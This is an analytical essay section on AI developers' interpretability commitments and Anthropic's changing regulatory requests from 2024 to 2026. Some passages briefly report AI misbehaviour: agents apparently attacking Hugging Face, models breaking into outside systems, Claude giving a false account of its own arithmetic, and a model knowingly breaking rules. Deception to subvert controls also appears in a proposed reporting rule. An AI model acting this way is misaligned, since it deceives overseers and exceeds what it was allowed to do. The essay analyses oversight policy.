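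### Staff, money and computing power

Knowing what resources a company devoted to a goal would help show whether it was a working target or only a hope, but the few available figures measure different things. OpenAI's 20% promise covered alignment research as a whole, of which interpretability was only one part.

Google DeepMind reported the computing resources it used for one large interpretability project, Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders released in 2024. The company said the project used about 15% as much computing power as training Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's small open models, and stored about 20 million gigabytes of the models' internal activity. These self-reported figures show that the project took substantial resources, but they don't measure the company's yearly spending. Those resources didn't guarantee useful results, since the company's interpretability team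 gave sparse autoencoders lower priority the following year.

Anthropic's spending on interpretability is harder to judge from its plans. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the company was "doubling down" on interpretability, which implies an increase but doesn't give its size. That April, Anthropic also joined a $50 million funding round for Goodfire, an interpretability company, but the total includes other investors' money. Anthropic's steady output of papers and tools shows that it employs a substantial team, but not whether the team is large enough to meet the 2027 goal or has grown since Amodei announced that goal.

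In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic estimated that its level 3 security standard would require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. The full text of the 2026 alignment goal contains no such estimate for interpretability. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, which they thought would cost relatively little. Such a commitment would also be easier to check than a research result, because a company can count its interpretability researchers without having a way to measure interpretability yet.

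## What the companies sought from lawmakers, and how officials used the promises

In 2024 Anthropic had to take a position on California's SB 1047, a bill introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener that could have bound the company. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans that met certain standards, and it would have let the state sue them for large penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic's letters about the bill would have been an obvious place to use interpretability to argue for light regulation.

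### California's first bill

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue over a poor safety plan when no catastrophe had happened. It called AI safety "a nascent field" and thought state agencies might be wrong about what prevents catastrophes. As evidence, it cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which its leaders, including Amodei, had drafted over several months. They still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

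Anthropic wanted the law to work by deterrence. Developers would have to publish safety plans and be honest about following them, but could choose what the plans contained. If a developer's weak plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. The state could still act in advance against an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic also wanted to remove the bill's proposed new regulator and give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents.

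In 2023 Anthropic had told NTIA only that interpretability was too undeveloped to mandate. In its July 2024 letter, it extended this argument to safety practices in general, saying they were too undeveloped for a state to enforce standards for them. Anthropic mentions interpretability once in the seven-page letter, when describing its own research, and doesn't suggest that better tools were coming.

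Legislators adopted many of the amendments. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. In this letter, Anthropic (2024) treated the immaturity of the field as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early", but also as a reason to push companies to develop the science of safety.

Amodei also wrote that a law requiring only transparency would have a serious weakness, because companies could declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He therefore wanted "harder incentives" too, such as liability for catastrophes. Eight months later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he asked for disclosure but not for these incentives.

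In the letter, he suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years (between August 2026 and August 2027), once best practices were better established. He also warned that serious misuse of AI might begin in as little as one to three years, so by his estimates the danger could arrive before the rules. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### Disclosure in 2025

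The next large dispute came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax bill. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported that Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times* because it would leave states unable to act, with no national policy as a backstop. He asked for a federal standard requiring developers to disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

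Amodei's opposition to the ban is evidence against the simplest suspicion, that Anthropic wanted as little regulation as possible, because a company with that aim could have welcomed the ban or kept quiet. His opposition is weaker evidence that Anthropic wanted demanding rules, since he noted that the company already released the information his standard would require.

Anthropic (2025) took a similar position when it endorsed SB 53, Wiener's second bill, on 8 September 2025. The bill required large developers to publish safety frameworks, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk before releasing powerful models, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers, and keep to their published commitments or pay penalties. Anthropic had requested the 15-day period the year before. It preferred this approach to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and wrote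 that the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many competitors already followed.

Anthropic argued that without SB 53, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It wanted later rules to require more detail about tests, and it wanted regulators to be able to update the requirements. Its argument did not mention interpretability, though it might have cited it to claim that disclosure was enough for now.

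That month Amodei and other Anthropic leaders went to Washington to meet policymakers and promote the government's use of Claude. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC, warning China is ‘moving even faster’*, he said "basic transparency requirements" were what the company had "always advocated for". This left out the tests he had asked the Senate in 2023 to make compulsory. Anthropic was then offering Claude to federal agencies for $1 for a year. Because it was trying to win customers in an administration that disliked regulation, it had a commercial reason to keep its requests modest.

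### Stricter requests in 2026

By May 2026, Anthropic had publicly proposed a "regulatory ladder" in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, with requirements that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic thought current models needed transparency and basic oversight, while the most advanced models might need rules closer to those for nuclear energy or finance. Under this approach, governments wouldn't have to wait for inspection methods to mature before tightening the rules.

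The company set itself a 1 July deadline to publish detailed proposals and counted its Advanced AI Framework, dated June, as meeting it. Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* the same month. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) quoted him as saying it was "time to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". He compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers.

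This came 22 months after the letter to Newsom, so Amodei's estimate of two to three years was close. But he had expected practices to be better established by then, and they were not clearly so. In the Framework, Anthropic still called the discipline of evaluating and governing AI "young". Amodei justified the change by pointing to the cybersecurity risks of new models, which had grown faster than the methods for assessing them.

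None of the duties that Anthropic's Framework sets out for developers mentions interpretability, but one would work better with it. A developer would have to tell the government within 15 days if a model used deception to subvert its controls outside a test and this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The 15 days would start when the developer discovered the incident or had good reason to believe it had happened. A developer that couldn't detect deception might have nothing to report, so better interpretability would make this rule more demanding in practice.

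### The draft bill of October 2026

Anthropic's next move was less consistent with its essays. On 16 October Politico reported that the company's representatives had been privately showing members of Congress a draft federal bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would require developers to test their models, disclose the findings and give independent evaluators access. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster, defined as more than $1 billion in losses, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

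An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the proposals in the Framework. In some respects it was narrower:

| Question | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| When could the government seek to block a model? | When the developer or an evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophic harm, or when required reports or evaluations are missing or inadequate | When the model poses an imminent risk above the thresholds for damage or casualties |
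| Who could act? | A government agency, possibly only through the courts | The Commerce Department, through a federal judge in Washington; no other federal body could suspend a model |
| What would happen to state laws? | They would stand unless Congress matched or exceeded the Framework's strongest measures | Federal law would override some of them |

The Framework also mentions imminent risk, but only as a possible ground for emergency measures before a court has ruled. Under the draft, the government couldn't block a model at all unless the risk was imminent. This matters for interpretability because an evaluator who found a hidden tendency to deceive by examining a model's internals might be unable to show that a catastrophe was near.

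*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, noted that the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These are the subjects of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed 13 months earlier. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. thezvi considered the draft stronger than that bill in some ways and weaker in others. Because the draft would displace so much state law, thezvi did not think it clearly better than passing nothing.

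Anthropic's own dealings with the government, rather than anything to do with interpretability, may explain part of the draft. CNA reported that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. After that, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved and other departments excluded.

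Amodei asked for much more on 30 November. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wanted authorities to be able to stop a dangerous model's training and internal use as well as its release. He also wanted companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Federal law would be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed the rules.

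He paired these requests with steps by Anthropic itself. The company postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January 2027, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not ready. It had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It would also test its own 14-day waiting period, far shorter than the one he proposed for the law.

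### The two proposals still due

On 19 October, three days after the Politico report, Anthropic added two policy goals to its Roadmap. The first is to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. The second is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for governing the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one.

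The Roadmap still listed both goals as open on 24 November. Amodei discussed both subjects in his essay six days later. Anthropic could try to count the essay towards the goals, as it counted the Framework towards an earlier goal, but Amodei called the essay "an early outline", which is less than the Roadmap promises on evaluators.

He also wrote that embedded evaluators had begun work. thezvi praised the companies for letting them in but thought the evaluators were not getting the full "employee-like access" Amodei had promised in September, partly because companies have intellectual property to hide. The proposal on evaluators is meant to specify the access they need, which should make this easier to judge. Access to a model's internal activity would be especially useful for checking claims about interpretability.

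### OpenAI and Google

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google sought lighter federal rules and fewer state laws without mentioning interpretability. According to Just Security, Google also asked that the law not hold developers responsible for every use of their models. Google argued that a company that deploys a model should usually be responsible for its misuse. Anthropic had argued almost the opposite to California in 2024. It wrote that a laptop manufacturer can't stop a terrorist from using a laptop, but AI developers can in principle train a model to avoid destructive behaviour. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it.

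In March 2025 OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" partnership with the government, but on 9 September 2026 Reuters reported that it was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. The report came seven weeks after OpenAI established that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The timing suggests that the attack influenced the company, although OpenAI had already published a plan for federal regulation in June. National rules could also serve its older aim of replacing state laws.

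Common Dreams judged Amodei's November proposal more detailed and explicit than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. So Anthropic, the company that has most emphasized interpretability in public, has also recently asked for the most specific restrictions. One would expect the reverse if companies made such promises mainly to obtain lighter rules.

### Why the requests changed

| Date | Anthropic's position | Main reason | Role of interpretability |
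|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Opposes SB 1047 unless legislators remove most enforcement before harm | Safety practices are still experimental | Appears only in a description of the company |
| August 2024 | Finds the amended bill probably worthwhile | Companies need honest plans and incentives to make them work | None |
| April 2025 | Asks for "light-touch rules" on disclosure | Inspection methods are too immature to mandate | Central |
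| June 2025 | Opposes the ban on state laws; wants a federal transparency standard | AI is advancing too fast for governments to do nothing | None reported |
| September 2025 | Endorses SB 53 | Competition could weaken voluntary disclosure | None |
| June 2026 | Wants compulsory testing, with power to block models | New models pose serious risks, above all to cybersecurity | None in the developers' duties |
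| October 2026 | Offers Congress a draft bill with a narrow blocking power | To put the Framework into law, according to the company | None reported |
| November 2026 | Wants binding limits on training, internal use and release | AI is speeding up its own development | One of several conditions for keeping control |

The rules Anthropic asked for became less strict between 2023 and 2025, as it published more impressive interpretability research. Progress in interpretability probably did not cause this change. In June and November 2026, Anthropic asked for its strictest rules since 2023, even though it was by then using interpretability tools to examine new models before release.

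The change of government partly explains the pattern. Amodei has said that transparency felt like all that was possible in those years, which was a reasonable judgement after Newsom's veto and Trump's return. But the change can't explain the letter Anthropic sent to California's Democratic legislature in July 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The attack on Hugging Face helps explain the calls for a slower pace in September and November, but not the Framework, which came out the month before the attack.

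What Anthropic asked for also seems to depend on the type of document. It asked for strict rules in Senate testimony and essays, where it described what a good law would do, and for weaker ones in July 2024 and October 2026, when it proposed the text of a bill. People often notice problems in a specific text that they would miss in a general principle, and the objections to SB 1047 were detailed enough to make this explanation plausible. A company can also use essays to gain a reputation for favouring regulation while using its drafts to limit its legal duties. There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right, and neither fits SB 53 very well, since Anthropic supported that bill as written.

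The April 2025 essay is the only one of these statements in which Amodei or Anthropic used the state of interpretability research to argue for lighter rules.

### How officials responded

America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, prioritised research into interpretability, the control of AI systems and resistance to attack. The later AI Forge programme has the same three research areas. In its response to the plan, Anthropic commended the administration for these priorities but would have liked the plan to do more for transparency, by doing more to require public reporting on safety tests.

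There is little reason to think that Amodei's 2027 goal persuaded officials to regulate less, because the administration was already looking for rules to remove before he announced it. Supporting research into a problem without regulating it roughly fits the reassurance reading, but that support can also mean that officials consider the problem unsolved.

Officials who opposed particular rules have given other reasons. Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Some federal legislators were more hostile to the bill than Anthropic was. Two days before Amodei's favourable letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter to the speaker of California's Assembly in which they found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" even after the amendments.

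Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reported. CNA reported that he also dismissed the calls to slow down as "negative forces". His argument about competition would apply whether or not anyone could see inside a model. China's *Global Times* instead described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". On that view, talk of safety helps American companies by bringing in rules that keep others out.

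Other officials wanted to go much further than Amodei. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Casar replied to the November essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams.

The best evidence for the reassurance reading would be an official who cited the 2027 goal, or a similar promise, as a reason to vote against a bill. Newsom, Trump and Casar did not do so in these remarks. Congress and the state legislatures hold many more hearings and publish many more reports than the few covered here, so such a case may well exist. Reassurance can also leave no record, since a less worried legislator may never introduce a bill.

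After Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". This was closer to plain reassurance than anything about the 2027 goal, but according to thezvi, Anthropic later walked it back. Amodei hopes interpretability will answer questions such as whether a model has misaligned goals. A confident statement about a model's goals today may therefore reassure legislators more than a promise to develop a tool by 2027 for identifying them.

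### Safety research as branding

Anthropic includes interpretability in descriptions of its purpose. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, the company said it aimed to make AI more reliable, interpretable and steerable. The description of Amodei's personal website calls Anthropic a company "dedicated to building AI systems that are steerable, interpretable and safe". A hurried reader could take these statements of purpose to mean that Claude is already interpretable, which Anthropic does not claim in its technical papers.

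Bullock criticized the gap between Anthropic's statements and its conduct most directly. On the day the November essay was published, he called it "very good" but wrote that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". His main evidence was that the company had supported only one federal bill, its own October draft, which did not do what the essay recommended. He concluded that Anthropic wanted to race towards AI that improves itself "with as little oversight from democratically accountable bodies as possible".

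The draft supports Bullock's complaint, but the conclusion that Anthropic wanted as little oversight as possible is too strong. Bullock had called the same draft "pretty reasonable" six weeks earlier. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, opposed the ban on state laws and told Newsom that the amended SB 1047 was probably worth having.

Nathan Calvin, another critic, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. His evidence, as summarised by thezvi, included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, RSP version 3.0's removal of unilateral commitments to pause, and the draft bill. Calvin also objected that, alongside the RSP, Anthropic had written a weaker "compliance framework" to satisfy the law, and that this framework had no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally.

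Amodei replied with his own list, which included SB 53, the delayed release of Claude Mythos, very strict filtering of biological information, support for export controls, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the company's long reports on its models. thezvi agreed that Anthropic had given up a good deal by doing these things, though he thought other considerations had forced it to act in several cases. As thezvi reports them, neither list mentions interpretability, Anthropic's best-known safety research, even though the critic and Amodei were arguing in late 2026 about whether the company was sincere about safety.

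Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project made a related criticism of Amodei's proposed law. They argued that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose in future, so approving models one by one could become "safety-washing", in which companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". They were criticizing regulation rather than interpretability research, but their argument would be weaker if there were a reliable method for detecting hidden flaws, and stronger if regulators trusted an unreliable one.

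Safety announcements also have a commercial side. Alberto noted that some readers took Amodei's September essay for "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", though he chose to take it at face value. In the November sequel, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own to protect Claude from theft, and that Claude had made this faster. Investors took this as good news about Claude, and Mynavi News reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day in response.

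Amodei openly treats reputation as part of his strategy. In the November essay he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. After a few people do this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, reputation helps spread real safety work, so even if interpretability helps Anthropic's brand, it may be more than branding. thezvi objects that candidates who want to fit in may name whatever practice they think Anthropic values, which would mislead the other companies about what attracts people.

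The best reply to the branding charge is that the companies publish findings a marketing department would leave out. thezvi, who is often critical of them, wrote that the risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often reveal things that are "rather embarrassing for the labs, very alarming, very enlightening, or all three". For example, Anthropic's interpretability research showed that Claude's explanation of how it did arithmetic was false, and that Claude Mythos 5 internally represented its actions as rule-breaking while it was breaking rules. Researchers working with the company also published tests in which an internal tool performed worse than simple conversation.

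This is good evidence of honest research, but weaker assurance that future reports will be honest. thezvi doubted that anyone could write a rule for risk reports that a determined company, including Anthropic, would find hard to game. A company also benefits from a reputation for candour, so it may disclose many small failures and still withhold a large one.

Bullock suggested a test that doesn't depend on judging Anthropic's motives, in which somebody writes the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports the bill. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws, but said he would love to be wrong. Amodei has said he intends to make passing such a law one of his top priorities.
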